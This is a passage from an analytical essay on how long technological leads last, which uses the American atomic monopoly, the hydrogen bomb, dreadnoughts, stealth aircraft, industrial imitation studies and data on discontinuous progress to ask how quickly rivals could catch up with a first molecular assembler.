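Makers of quantum devices have the longest experience of placing single atoms. *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (Schofield, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers remove chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface and let a gas such as phosphine react at the bare spots, which leaves phosphorus atoms there. Researchers first placed individual phosphorus atoms this way in 2003 and have since made single-atom transistors and small quantum circuits. With arsenic, about 97 per cent of attempts succeed. However, the roadmap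 rules out the method for making whole wafers of commercial devices because it is too slow. Its contributors suggest making the larger features with extreme ultraviolet light, which is fast and already used in chip factories. They expect it to reach a resolution of about 8 nanometres soon, which is fine by industrial standards but still much coarser than a single atom.

Electron microscopes may have more room to speed up. Their beams can move single atoms within a material, and each step typically takes an operator seconds. Schofield and colleagues say that the instruments should be capable of hundreds of steps a second under automatic control. At 200 a second, 20 million steps would take about 28 hours. Much of the present slowness therefore comes from the way people run the instruments. Nobody can yet build a machine this way, however, because the beam mostly rearranges or carves material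 that is already there.

Some companies use the vocabulary of molecular manufacturing for other technologies. *ATLANT 3D Scales Atomic-Level Additive Manufacturing for Chips and AI* describes a machine that lays down very thin layers of more than 450 materials in chosen places. The machine is for research, not mass production, and does not position individual atoms. Atomic Machines' *The Matter Compiler* advertises an automated plant that turns digital designs into "micro-machines". Both products might be commercially important, and the second does aim at the general-purpose manufacturing of Hanson's milder scenarios, but neither is anything like an assembler.

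DNA and proteins have almost the opposite strengths to the microscopes. Researchers can fold DNA strands into planned shapes in solution, making enormous numbers of copies at once. Brevix's newsletter *MNT Weekly Delta* (2026) lists recent design rules for folding the strands faster and with fewer failures. Living cells can also make designed proteins and already copy themselves, so the main obstacle on this route is the range of products rather than closure. Soft molecules that work in water cannot build diamond machinery directly.

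### How much warning rivals would have

None of the microscopes can make any of its own parts. CBN's method needs specially synthesised molecules, purpose-made silicon chips and custom hardware. Many stages lie between an 18-atom pattern and a machine that copies itself from feedstock, and most of them would be worth publishing or selling. The Canadian government helped pay for CBN's work, and the roadmap alone has contributors in seven countries. So far, different laboratories have been developing the chemistry and the control systems gradually and in public, much as both Hanson and Yudkowsky expected.

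Production could still rise abruptly at the end, because small tools make their own weight in product much sooner than large ones. The first working molecular arm might be far more productive for its weight than the microscope that built it, even if its chemistry was no better. The softer machines in Drexler's backward chain might make the rise more gradual, but laboratories could also go quickly from making almost nothing to making useful quantities.

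A rival that watched only for products might therefore have almost no warning, while one that followed the research would probably have years. If it used those years to build up its own programme, it might be only a stage or two behind when the leader's assembler first copied itself. Automated laboratories might complete each stage in a month. If the leader's assemblers doubled daily, it would then have a billion by the time a rival one stage behind got its first. Together they would weigh less than a microgram if they were copies of Drexler's minimal assembler, or about four milligrams if they followed Freitas and Merkle's heavier design.

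## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The atomic bomb provides the best record of how quickly a determined rival can catch up and what a leader can do in the meantime. The United States tested the first bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 and dropped two on Japan that August. The Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the American test.

People who expect a sudden jump can argue that four years is a very long time for a group whose machines double every day. Sceptics can reply that the Soviet Union, though devastated by war, caught up years before most American experts expected, and that the United States never came close to controlling it. The disagreement depends on what took the Soviet Union four years and why the United States gained so little in that time, because an assembler might change either.

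### Forecasts of a Soviet bomb

In the autumn of 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime research, warned that the Soviet Union could develop a bomb in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, told a government committee in the spring of 1945 that the Soviets would need twenty, according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, quotes three different estimates that Groves gave later that year: seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace in September, five to twenty in October, and fifteen to twenty in November.

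Physicists who had met their Soviet colleagues before the war usually expected a Soviet bomb sooner. Leo Szilard said six years in 1945, and Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz said five in 1946. But Arthur Compton, who had run the project's Chicago laboratory, said in 1948 that he would not be surprised if the Soviets had no bomb before 1970. Gordin also noticed that the popular forecast stayed at five years as time passed. In 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) put the most probable date at mid-1953, and repeated that estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test.

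Groves knew more about the bomb than anyone, yet his forecasts were among the worst, partly because he knew a secret that few other forecasters did. An Anglo-American trust under his direction had gained control of 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, most of it in the Belgian Congo. But hardly anyone had looked for uranium before the war, because it had few uses apart from yellow pigment. Once governments looked, they found plenty in poorer ores. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, reports that the Soviet Union often worked with ore containing only 1 or 2 per cent uranium, while the best ore in American hands contained 50 per cent or more.

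The CIA had evidence that the Soviets were producing uranium metal on a large scale. In early 1947 an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. Calcium that pure is used to extract uranium metal from ore, and each month's shipment was enough to produce about 60 tons of uranium. The analysts trusted prewar geological surveys over the shipping records and decided that Soviet ore reserves were too small to support such a programme. They concluded that the Soviets had, at most, a small pilot reactor.

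Groves also had a low opinion of Soviet industry, and American businessmen encouraged this view. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, describes what they told him in May and June 1945. An official of the chemical company DuPont recalled Soviet workers who let machinery "pound itself to death". The vice-president of Union Carbide thought the Soviets would need at least ten years to build a plant like the one at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which separated the rare explosive form of uranium by pumping a gas through millions of fine barriers. DuPont's president estimated at least four or five years for a plant like the one at Hanford, Washington, which made plutonium in reactors.

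Either highly enriched uranium or plutonium is enough to make a bomb. The Soviet Union had no highly enriched uranium until 1951, but its first bomb used plutonium, so DuPont's president was nearly right about the plutonium plant, the only one that bomb required. A leader who has solved a problem in several ways at once, as the Americans had, can easily overestimate how much a follower needs to do.

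Gordin gives Groves some credit, because the shortage of uranium and the ruined economy did slow the Soviet project most. But Groves did not allow for a dictator who could put the bomb ahead of his people's most basic needs and strip factories from occupied Europe to build it. His mistake had practical consequences because he believed the bomb would give the United States a long-term military and diplomatic advantage. The owner of a first assembler would also have to guess how long its lead would last, although it could measure its own exploitation time as it went along.

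### How the Soviet Union caught up

Soviet agents began delivering atomic secrets well before the Americans had a bomb. In the autumn of 1941 John Cairncross, a British civil servant, passed on the findings of a secret British committee, which had concluded that a bomb was feasible. The Soviet government did nothing with them. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trick to waste Soviet resources. The historian David Holloway, whose book *Stalin and the Bomb* is the standard account, estimates that the Soviet project still had no more than about a thousand people in early 1945. He describes its growth in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018).

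Some of the most useful secrets were very short. Soviet physicists had considered only a uniform mixture of uranium and the material that slows its neutrons, so they had calculated that a reactor needed enriched uranium, which they could not make. In 1943 they learned through espionage that the British and Americans were planning reactors that used natural uranium. They reconsidered and almost immediately found that lumps of uranium arranged in a lattice would work. The philosopher Toby Ord relates this episode in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), and adds that spies told the Soviets that such reactors would make plutonium and that plutonium would work in a bomb.

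Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who joined the British team at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, gave the Soviets the design. Plutonium tends to start its chain reaction too early, so a bomb that fires one piece into another will fizzle. The Americans instead used shaped explosives to crush a ball of plutonium from all sides, a method called implosion. Fuchs described the bomb in detail, with dimensions, and the Soviets copied it because they were in a hurry. David Greenglass, a machinist, and Theodore Hall, a young physicist, also passed on information about implosion. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Project* (2019) reported that historians had identified another spy at Los Alamos, an engineer named Oscar Seborer.

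Some of the information the Soviet project used was public. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published the Smyth Report, an official history of the project to build the bomb. Groves had commissioned it to make clear what scientists could and could not discuss. It covered uranium separation, reactors and plutonium but left out implosion. The first edition also contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which products of the chain reaction absorb neutrons and can shut the reactor down. The editors removed that sentence from the second edition. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and inferred from the deletion that the problem was important.

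Most importantly, Hiroshima proved that a bomb would work. Until then, any government that paid for one risked spending a fortune on nothing. Two weeks after the bombing, Stalin set up a special committee to run a crash programme, and he later told the programme's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, to spare no expense. By 1951, over 600,000 people were working on the programme in some capacity. About 200,000 of them were in Eastern Europe, mainly mining uranium in East Germany, and more than 100,000 were prospecting and mining in the Soviet Union. The Manhattan Project had employed about 125,000 people at its peak.

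The Soviets also took materials and specialists from Germany. A search party found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov said this saved a year on the first experimental reactor. Nikolaus Riehl, who had produced uranium metal for the Nazi government, then produced it for Stalin and received the highest Soviet honour.

Historians' estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet Union are fairly close. Ord gives the usual figure as one to two years, and an essay from the Federation of American Scientists gives about two. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book, gives 1951 or 1952 as the likely date of a Soviet bomb without intelligence, which implies a saving of two to three years. Without spies, the American lead would probably have been six or seven years instead of four.

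Even that may overstate how much the stolen blueprints mattered. The historian Richard Rhodes, whom Ord cites, thinks the Soviets saved time mainly by learning about plutonium in March 1943 instead of August 1945, when they would have learned of it from the Smyth Report anyway. The Soviets also needed plutonium to make use of any plutonium bomb design. Kurchatov had promised a bomb by 1947, but uranium was scarce and his first production reactor had to close for a year, so the bomb came two years late.

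The physicists also could not simply follow the stolen papers. Kurchatov was forbidden to say where his ideas came from, so he suggested promising lines of research at meetings, and his colleagues, who admired his intuition, worked out the results themselves. They were able to do this because the Soviet Union had built a strong school of physics before the war. Information helped most when a government was willing to commit enormous resources to using it. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos but still did not test a bomb until 1952.

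### What the Americans could do with four years

The official numbers of American bombs, from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993), are much smaller than many people at the time imagined:

| Year | Bombs held |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |

An unofficial estimate, NRDC's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*, is higher for every year but shows the same pattern. About a month after the war, air force planners had asked Groves for at least 123 bombs and ideally 466. The United States did not have 123 until its monopoly was almost over.

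The main obstacle was the supply of explosive material. According to Ord, the Americans were making enough enriched uranium at the end of the war for one Hiroshima-type bomb every two months. Building the plants had taken about two-thirds of the project's $1.8 billion, and finishing one bomb did not help produce the next. The jump in the stockpile after 1947 came largely from engineering. Tests in the Pacific in spring 1948 proved new bomb cores that used the material more efficiently, and production moved from the laboratory to something like an assembly line. The stockpile doubled about every six and a half months between 1947 and 1949, but only because people kept improving the designs and factories.

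Stored bombs also had to be assembled before use, and in April 1947 none was fully assembled. Each weighed over five tons, and a trained crew needed almost a day to put it together, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. By January 1949 the air force had more than 120 aircraft able to carry atomic bombs but only six assembly teams. If each team finished one bomb a day, preparing the 50 bombs held in 1948 would have taken more than a week, and preparing the 170 held in 1949 would have taken about a month.

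Holloway mentions a later study from Sarov, the Soviet counterpart of Los Alamos, that examined when the United States could have won a war. It concluded that the roughly 1,000 bombs the Americans had in 1953 would not have been enough, but that by 1957, with perhaps 5,000 weapons, many of them far more powerful, they could have turned the Soviet Union into a radioactive desert. If the study was right, the American exploitation time was between eight and twelve years, while the American lead lasted only four. A 1945 bomb could destroy a city, but a handful of them could not defeat a country that had just won a war in which it lost 26 or 27 million people.

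### Threats, preventive war and international control

Some American leaders hoped that they would not need to fight. James Byrnes, who became secretary of state in July 1945, thought the monopoly would make the Soviets more manageable. Stalin expected this and resolved to give nothing away. He told a journalist in 1946 that atomic bombs frightened only people with weak nerves. Thanks to Fuchs, he also knew roughly how few bombs the United States had, which members of Congress did not know. In a 1949 speech quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law governing atomic energy, asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred.

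The monopoly won the Americans few concessions. According to Carnegie Quarterly, Holloway found that Washington never devised a clear strategy for using the bomb to win them. Soviet negotiators took a hard line on Eastern Europe, and in 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin while the United States was still the only atomic power. Stalin did not want a war, and he thought one unlikely for twenty or thirty years because the Americans were demobilising and tired of fighting. He was willing to raise tensions to show that the bomb had not intimidated him.

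A few people wanted to go further, including the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who argued in the late 1940s for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. The American government did not adopt a policy of preventive war, partly because its stockpile was small, though that was probably not the only reason. By 1953 the United States had about 1,000 bombs and the Soviet Union perhaps a tenth as many, and the Americans still did not attack. But the Soviets could have retaliated by then, which makes this weaker evidence that something other than the small stockpile had held the Americans back earlier. Nobody knows what Truman would have done in 1946 with 1,000 bombs and an opponent that had none.

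Others wanted to give the monopoly up. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had suggested in July 1945 that it might be used to change the character of the Soviet state, but by September he had decided that this would not work. *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (Stimson, 1945) recommended a direct approach to Moscow instead. Another adviser suggested, in a letter published in the State Department's records, that the United States might stop making bombs and lock up those it had if Britain and the Soviet Union made matching promises. Military leaders doubted that anyone could police such an agreement. According to a paper considered by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, no realistic system of inspection was yet in sight.

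In March 1946 an American committee produced the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report. It proposed an international authority to run the dangerous parts of the atomic industry, with the United States disclosing its knowledge in stages. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a stricter version to the United Nations that June. Under the Baruch Plan, no country could veto the punishment of violators, and the Americans would give up their bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted all bombs banned and destroyed first. Each side asked the other to take the greater risk at the start, and the plan had effectively failed by the end of the year.

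Better diplomacy might have reduced the mistrust, but it probably would not have preserved the monopoly. Holloway began his research sympathetic to the physicist Niels Bohr, who had wanted to tell Stalin about the bomb before it was used. But Holloway came to think that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb anyway.

### The hydrogen bomb

The hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to set off the fusion of light atoms, provides another measure of the American lead over the Soviet Union. The Americans tested a device of about ten megatons, hundreds of times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, in November 1952. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a design by Andrei Sakharov that surrounded the explosive core with layers of fusion fuel. It produced 400 kilotons, mostly from ordinary fission, and could not be scaled up indefinitely. The Soviets tested a two-stage bomb of the American kind, with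 a yield of 1.6 megatons, in November 1955. The American lead was therefore nine months if Sakharov's 1953 design counts as a hydrogen bomb, and three years if only a two-stage bomb does.

Espionage seems to have contributed much less this time. Fuchs had passed on an early American concept in 1948, but Sakharov's group did not receive it, and Holloway finds no sign that intelligence lay behind Sakharov's design. Soviet officials were not even sure that the 1952 explosion had been thermonuclear. They learned from the radioactive debris of American tests in 1954 that such a bomb worked, and then found the two-stage principle themselves. A 1955 letter to the Soviet leadership said only that the Americans had probably discovered it too.

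The Soviets caught up sooner on the hydrogen bomb than on the atomic bomb, despite having fewer secrets to work from, because they started almost level. They already had reactors, weapons laboratories and experienced designers, and they had been studying the problem since the 1940s. Stalin approved a full programme within a month of Truman's announcement on 31 January 1950 that the United States would develop a hydrogen bomb. In 1945 his government had waited for a successful test before doing so. For a rival that starts almost level, the three-year gap for the hydrogen bomb may be a better guide than the four-year gap for the atomic bomb, although the United States spent part of its effort during those years on weapons it could use at once.

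### What an assembler would change

The Americans had only a few bombs, and the plants that made them grew at the pace of ordinary construction. An assembler is supposed to remove that bottleneck by making more assemblers. If its owner needed a year to multiply it into an industry and test the first complex products, a four-year lead would leave three years in which no one else had anything comparable. Even the nine months between the first American and Soviet fusion tests might be enough for simple products. The atomic case supports Drexler on this point, since leads of several years do occur, and the slow production that kept the Americans from exploiting theirs need not apply to assemblers.

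The same difference would also help the follower, though. The Soviet Union spent much of its four years finding and mining uranium and building reactors. A country that wanted an assembler would need no rare ore or large mining workforce, and its first working device could multiply just as the leader's had. The time needed to build that device would depend on the difficulty of the chemistry and engineering, for which the bomb is a poor guide. If the last steps were mostly a matter of knowing which reactions worked, a short message from a spy could help as much as the news about natural uranium did in 1943.

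Fast growth would also make information go out of date sooner. Fuchs's reports helped Stalin because the stockpile grew slowly, so figures that were months old were still roughly right. If assemblers doubled daily, an accurate count would be too low by a factor of 16,000 two weeks later. A rival could not safely dismiss a small number, as Stalin did, and would have more reason to treat the first credible report as an emergency.

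Self-replication would not keep assemblers secret or make a rival less determined to build them. The Manhattan Project had wartime censorship, isolated laboratories and a general obsessed with security, yet the Soviets still obtained thousands of pages of documents. Stalin's crash programme began two weeks after Hiroshima, when the United States had almost no bombs left. A government that had followed the research on assemblers might start its own programme even sooner.

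Even with an assembler, Truman's government would still have had to persuade a war-weary public to threaten or attack a recent ally, and to decide what it wanted from a victory. Faster production would have left it less time to do this, because the period in which it could act safely might have lasted only months, and nobody in Washington would have known when it would end.

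## How long other technical leads have lasted

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the American atomic lead with five other races between the superpowers. For each, he estimated how many months passed before the second country matched the first.

| Technology | Leader | Months until the other superpower followed |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States | 49 |
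| Hydrogen bomb | United States | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States | 4 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States | 60 |

Bostrom concluded that lags of a few months to a few years are typical of strategically important projects. He wanted to know whether the first group to build a machine far more intelligent than people could gain a decisive strategic advantage, his term for a technological and other superiority great enough for complete world domination. His answer, like the case for a sudden jump, depends on how lead time compares with exploitation time. If a project goes from human-level to vastly superhuman machines in days or weeks, a second project is very unlikely to be doing so at the same time, but if the change takes decades, several projects will probably go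 through it together. If an assembler's owner needed about a year to exploit it, three of the six leads would have been long enough and the other three far too short.

The three short leads all come from one rocketry competition between the Soviet Union and the United States, so the table has fewer independent cases than rows. Modified versions of the Soviet R-7 missile launched both the first satellite and the first person into space. Both countries had learned from captured German rockets and engineers, so they started nearly level.

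The lags also depend on what counts as success. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in April 1961. The American Alan Shepard reached space 23 days later, but no American reached orbit until ten months after Gagarin. For missiles, the definition can even change which country led. Bostrom gives 1959 for the United States and 1960 for the Soviet Union, roughly when each had a missile ready for use. But *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) dates the first successful test of the Soviet R-7 to August 1957. The American Atlas did not fly its full range until November 1958, which puts the Soviet Union ahead by fifteen months.

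A lag of months can also matter more late in a race than early. Bostrom imagines a project that takes nine months to reach the point where its machine does most of the work of improving itself, and only three more to finish. A rival six months behind is still three months short of that point when the leader finishes. Bostrom compares the projects to two cyclists climbing a hill, with the gap between them widening once the leader starts downhill.

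Leads used to last much longer. China kept silk production to itself for over two thousand years and executed people who revealed the technique. Around AD 300, a Japanese expedition captured some silkworm eggs and four girls, and forced the girls to explain the craft. Chinese potters were making porcelain by about AD 600, but Europeans, who had long bought and admired porcelain, mastered making it only in the eighteenth century.

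The length of a technical lead depends a great deal on how much of the idea, the design and the production base the follower already has. The production base is the materials, machines and skilled people that turn a design into a product. European potters, for example, knew that porcelain was possible and what it looked like, but they lacked the right clay and a way to fire it.

### Rivals who needed only the idea

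With superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, other researchers had little more than an idea to copy. Grace writes that physicists raised the record temperature slowly from 1911 until 1986, when researchers found that a ceramic, a kind of material nobody had expected much from, could superconduct at about 30 kelvin. The discoverers published their result, and anyone with an ordinary materials laboratory could follow it up. Other researchers started trying similar materials, and the record passed 90 kelvin in 1987 and reached about 125 in 1988.

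Secrecy can preserve a lead of this kind for a few years, until somebody else has the same idea. In the early 1970s, cryptographers working for British intelligence discovered the main principles of public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate privately without first sharing a secret key. According to Bostrom, academics independently found the two best-known methods and published them in 1976 and 1978.

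HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship that entered service in December 1906, was a sudden advance built largely from ideas already in circulation. Most battleships had four heavy guns and a mixture of smaller ones, while *Dreadnought* had ten heavy guns and steam turbines that made it faster than any other battleship. The Italian engineer Vittorio Cuniberti had publicly proposed a ship with only heavy guns in 1903. The US Congress authorised two such ships in March 1905, seven months before work on *Dreadnought*'s hull began. Japan had also started one, but ran short of heavy guns and finished it with guns of different sizes. Britain finished first mainly because it built its ship in fourteen months, partly by using guns meant for other battleships.

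Germany's first answer, SMS *Nassau*, entered service in October 1909, and the first American one, USS *Michigan*, in January 1910. Britain had led Germany by 34 months and the United States by 37. Both ships used older piston engines and were slower than *Dreadnought*, but they had enough heavy guns to fight it. Both countries already had large shipyards, steelworks and gun factories, so they spent most of the delay redesigning and building ships.

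Britain used its lead to build more of the new ships. By the time *Nassau* was ready, the Royal Navy had four battleships of the new type and three battlecruisers, which carried similar guns but less armour. But the new type also reduced the value of Britain's existing fleet, the largest in the world. Britain still had about forty of its older battleships in the First World War and used them mostly for secondary work. Germany could now compete in a class where Britain had started with one ship, instead of having to overcome a lead of dozens. In 1914, Britain led Germany in the new type by only about three to two.

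A leader whose strength depends on what it already owns may therefore lose something by making a breakthrough first. Britain's naval chief, John Fisher, accepted this because he thought other navies would build such ships anyway, and the American and Japanese plans suggest he was right.

### Rivals who had to work out the design

Companies copy one another's products far more often than states copy weapons, so there are more cases to study. Edwin Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes a study he published with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner in 1981. They asked firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries about 48 new products. Competitors had already imitated 34 of them, and the innovating firms estimated what imitating the other 14 would require.

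On average, legally imitating a product cost 65 per cent as much as creating it and took 70 per cent as long. But for about half of the products, imitation took either less than 40 per cent of the original development time or longer than the original development. For about one product in seven, the imitator had to spend at least as much as the innovator, often because the innovator had specialised know-how, gained from making related products and not disclosed in patents.

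Patents slowed competitors less than one might expect. Firms reported that a patent raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11 per cent, although the median was about 30 per cent for prescription drugs, whose composition competitors could often determine quickly. Competitors had imitated 60 per cent of the successful patented products within four years of their introduction.

These ratios measure the length of the imitator's project, not the innovator's lead. The lead also depends on when the imitator starts. If the innovator takes a time D to develop the product, the imitator starts a time s after the innovator, and imitation takes a fraction r of the original time, the lead is

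L = s + rD − D.

Suppose an innovator takes five years to develop a product and an imitator needs 70 per cent of that time, or three and a half years. An imitator who starts on launch day will finish three and a half years after the innovator. One who starts 18 months after the innovator began will finish on the same day as the innovator.

Starting that early is realistic. In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms and found that rivals generally knew about a decision to develop a product within 12 to 18 months. Once a new product or process existed, they generally had detailed information about how it worked within about a year. But an imitator that starts before the product exists has nothing to take apart and will probably need more than 70 per cent of the innovator's time. If it starts 18 months late and needs as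 long as the innovator did, it will finish 18 months behind.

Much of this information spreads without spying. Eric von Hippel (1988), in *The Sources of Innovation*, explains that engineers often cannot find the specialised know-how they need in publications. They can take the time to develop it themselves or ask other specialists, and those most likely to know are often engineers at competing firms.

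Later work on scientific and technical citations gives longer times. In *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* (2006), Adams, Clemmons and Stephan measured the most common delay before new work was cited elsewhere. Between firms, it was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Researchers usually learn of work well before they cite it, since they have to use it and publish first, so these figures are compatible with Mansfield's. They also suggest that firms take several years to use what they learn, even when nobody is hiding it.

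### Skills that the documents leave out

Some of the products Mansfield studied were expensive to imitate because they required know-how. Part of that know-how is tacit knowledge, which is missing from the documents and which people pass on through practice and personal contact. A baker can read in a recipe that dough should be kneaded until it feels right, but has to learn that feel from another baker or by trial and error.

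In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi looked for this kind of knowledge in how people learn to design nuclear weapons. The paper also appears in MacKenzie's book *Knowing Machines*. If physics and drawings were enough, a country with the right explosive material and a detailed diagram should find the rest fairly easy.

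Some of the physicists who set up Los Alamos expected the atomic bomb project to need few people. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, thought that about six theorists could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later its technical staff numbered about 3,000, mostly because what had seemed like practical details, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles, turned out to be very hard.

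Computers later took over much of the calculation, but designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that they still relied on judgement. Their programs had up to a million lines but left out important physics, and they considered a prediction good if a test came within 25 per cent of it. A new designer with a suitable background took about five years to become useful. One experienced designer had tried to put everything he knew into a secret textbook and failed. Factory workers also had skills that were hard to replace. In one bonding process, they could tell by eye, better than with any instrument, when a metal surface was clean enough.

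The second American weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, shows how well a new group could do with another laboratory's documents but without its close cooperation. Livermore opened in 1952, and staff with the right clearance could read everything Los Alamos had written down. But few of them had designed a weapon, and the two laboratories did not get on. Livermore's first two bombs fizzled in 1953, one so badly that it left its supporting tower standing. Its first hydrogen bomb produced less than a tenth of the expected energy, and its first success came in March 1955. But lack of skill was not the only reason the first two bombs failed, because Livermore had tried an unusual explosive material in them.

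Britain had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and from 1947 they tried to copy the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. They could list its parts from memory, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that would hold molten plutonium without reacting with it. Their explosive castings shrank unevenly, and they filled the gaps with PVC tape. They also had to change the design because Britain wanted to finish assembling the bomb in flight. The copy took five years, longer than the original. Pakistan reportedly had a proven Chinese design and still needed several years to master implosion.

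MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge weaknesses in the evidence. Nearly all these countries also had to produce their own uranium or plutonium, so nobody can tell how long design alone would have taken. Some of the designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to stress that written knowledge was not enough. The first foreign tests had apparently all succeeded by the time of the study, which would be surprising if people could learn the skill only from someone who already had it. Evidently, people without a teacher can recreate it, given enough time and staff.

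Buying equipment can replace some of the skill. A programme in the 1990s could buy computers, furnaces and presses that Los Alamos had to design or do without. Iraq had bought many of these and still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. But it was also short of enriched uranium, so its failure alone is weak evidence of how much tacit knowledge matters.

Tacit knowledge also seems to matter less for later steps. Of the four countries that followed the United States from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb, three took less time between the two than the Americans had. A follower may therefore take a long time to achieve its first success but reach its second soon afterwards, so the lag on a single invention is a poor guide to how long a general superiority will last.

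### Rivals who needed a new production base

Stealth aircraft have been much harder to copy than battleships, even though part of the theory behind them was never secret. In 1962 the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a method for calculating how radar waves scatter from edges, and American engineers used it to design the F-117, which entered service in 1983. Russia's first stealth fighter entered service 37 years later, in 2020. The Soviet collapse and the shortage of money that followed account for much of this delay.

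China had more money and extensive access to American secrets. In 2016 a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, pleaded guilty in an American court to conspiring to steal data on military aircraft, including the F-22 and F-35 fighters. China's first stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, more than eleven years after the F-22, and early J-20s used Russian engines.

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that this slowness has become normal for advanced weapons. They compare the Anglo-German naval race of 1890 to 1915 with China's attempts to match American stealth fighters. Imperial Germany could build a battleship comparable to *Dreadnought* because its industry already made similar things. Weapons have since become much more complicated, which has made them harder to copy even with the help of globalisation and better communications. The Gillis conclude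 that imitation no longer saves a country time or money.

The Diplomat's *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US Through Intellectual Property Theft Doomed?* (2019) emphasizes the industrial base most. It argues that, if the Gillis are right, the advantage of moving first in military technology may be growing, although scholars had generally thought it was shrinking. Jet engines show why stolen drawings might not be enough. Their turbine blades work in gas hotter than the melting point of the blades' metal, so manufacturers grow each blade as a single crystal with tiny cooling channels inside. A drawing gives the blade's shape but may not show how to stop the crystal from forming defects as it cools, which manufacturers learned by spoiling many blades.

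Extremely minor imperfections are also enough to make a modern weapon system fail or to expose an aircraft to enemy countermeasures, the Gillis write in War on the Rocks. A copy of a stealth aircraft that is 99 per cent right may still be visible on radar, so it would cost more than an ordinary aircraft without being stealthy.

Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the Gillis in a *Correspondence* (2019) in the same journal, *International Security*. One difficulty with the Gillis' argument is that it depends on what counts as catching up. China did not need an aircraft as good as the F-22 to weaken the American position near its coast, since it could also build missiles that threaten airfields and ships. The Gillis accept that better radar and signal processing have eroded some of the advantage of early stealth aircraft. Since 2019, China has also started fitting its own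 engines to the J-20 and has built the aircraft in large numbers. Complexity seems to have delayed China by a decade or more without stopping it.

Even so, eleven years is much longer than any lag in Bostrom's table. In 1945 the Soviet Union also had to create a production base, and it did so in four years. But that was a crash programme for one product, the atomic bomb, which only had to work once and did not have to be cheap or refined. A fighter engine has to run for thousands of hours, and a country needs hundreds of them.

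### How often technology jumps

All these leads began with an advance, but not necessarily a large one. If technology usually improves in small steps, the leader is seldom far ahead in capability, even if rivals take years to catch up. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examines how often technology departs from this pattern, using 38 measures of technical progress, such as the height of buildings and the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

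AI Impacts measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a quantity had been growing by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. The researchers called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if it clearly broke with the earlier trend. Twelve of the 38 measures, or 32 per cent, had at least one jump that was both large and robust, and ten events produced all of these jumps.

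The 32 per cent is too high for technology in general, and AI Impacts calls it a loose upper bound, because the group looked for measures that seemed likely to contain jumps. In *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020), Nuño Sempere separately judged that about a quarter of 50 technologies had probably involved a big jump. AI Impacts had already examined eight items on his list. He had marked seven of these as plausible big jumps and one as a maybe, but AI Impacts' data confirmed only three. If his other judgements were right equally often, the share would be nearer one in ten. These numbers are small, but large jumps appear to be uncommon rather than extremely rare.

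Several of the ten jumps gave their owners little. Grace describes the *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858 that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. By many measures nobody built a larger one for forty years, but its owners never filled the holds and ran it at a loss. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, also from 1858, cut the time to send a short message from over a week to minutes or hours, but it failed after about a month, and the next working cable came eight years later.

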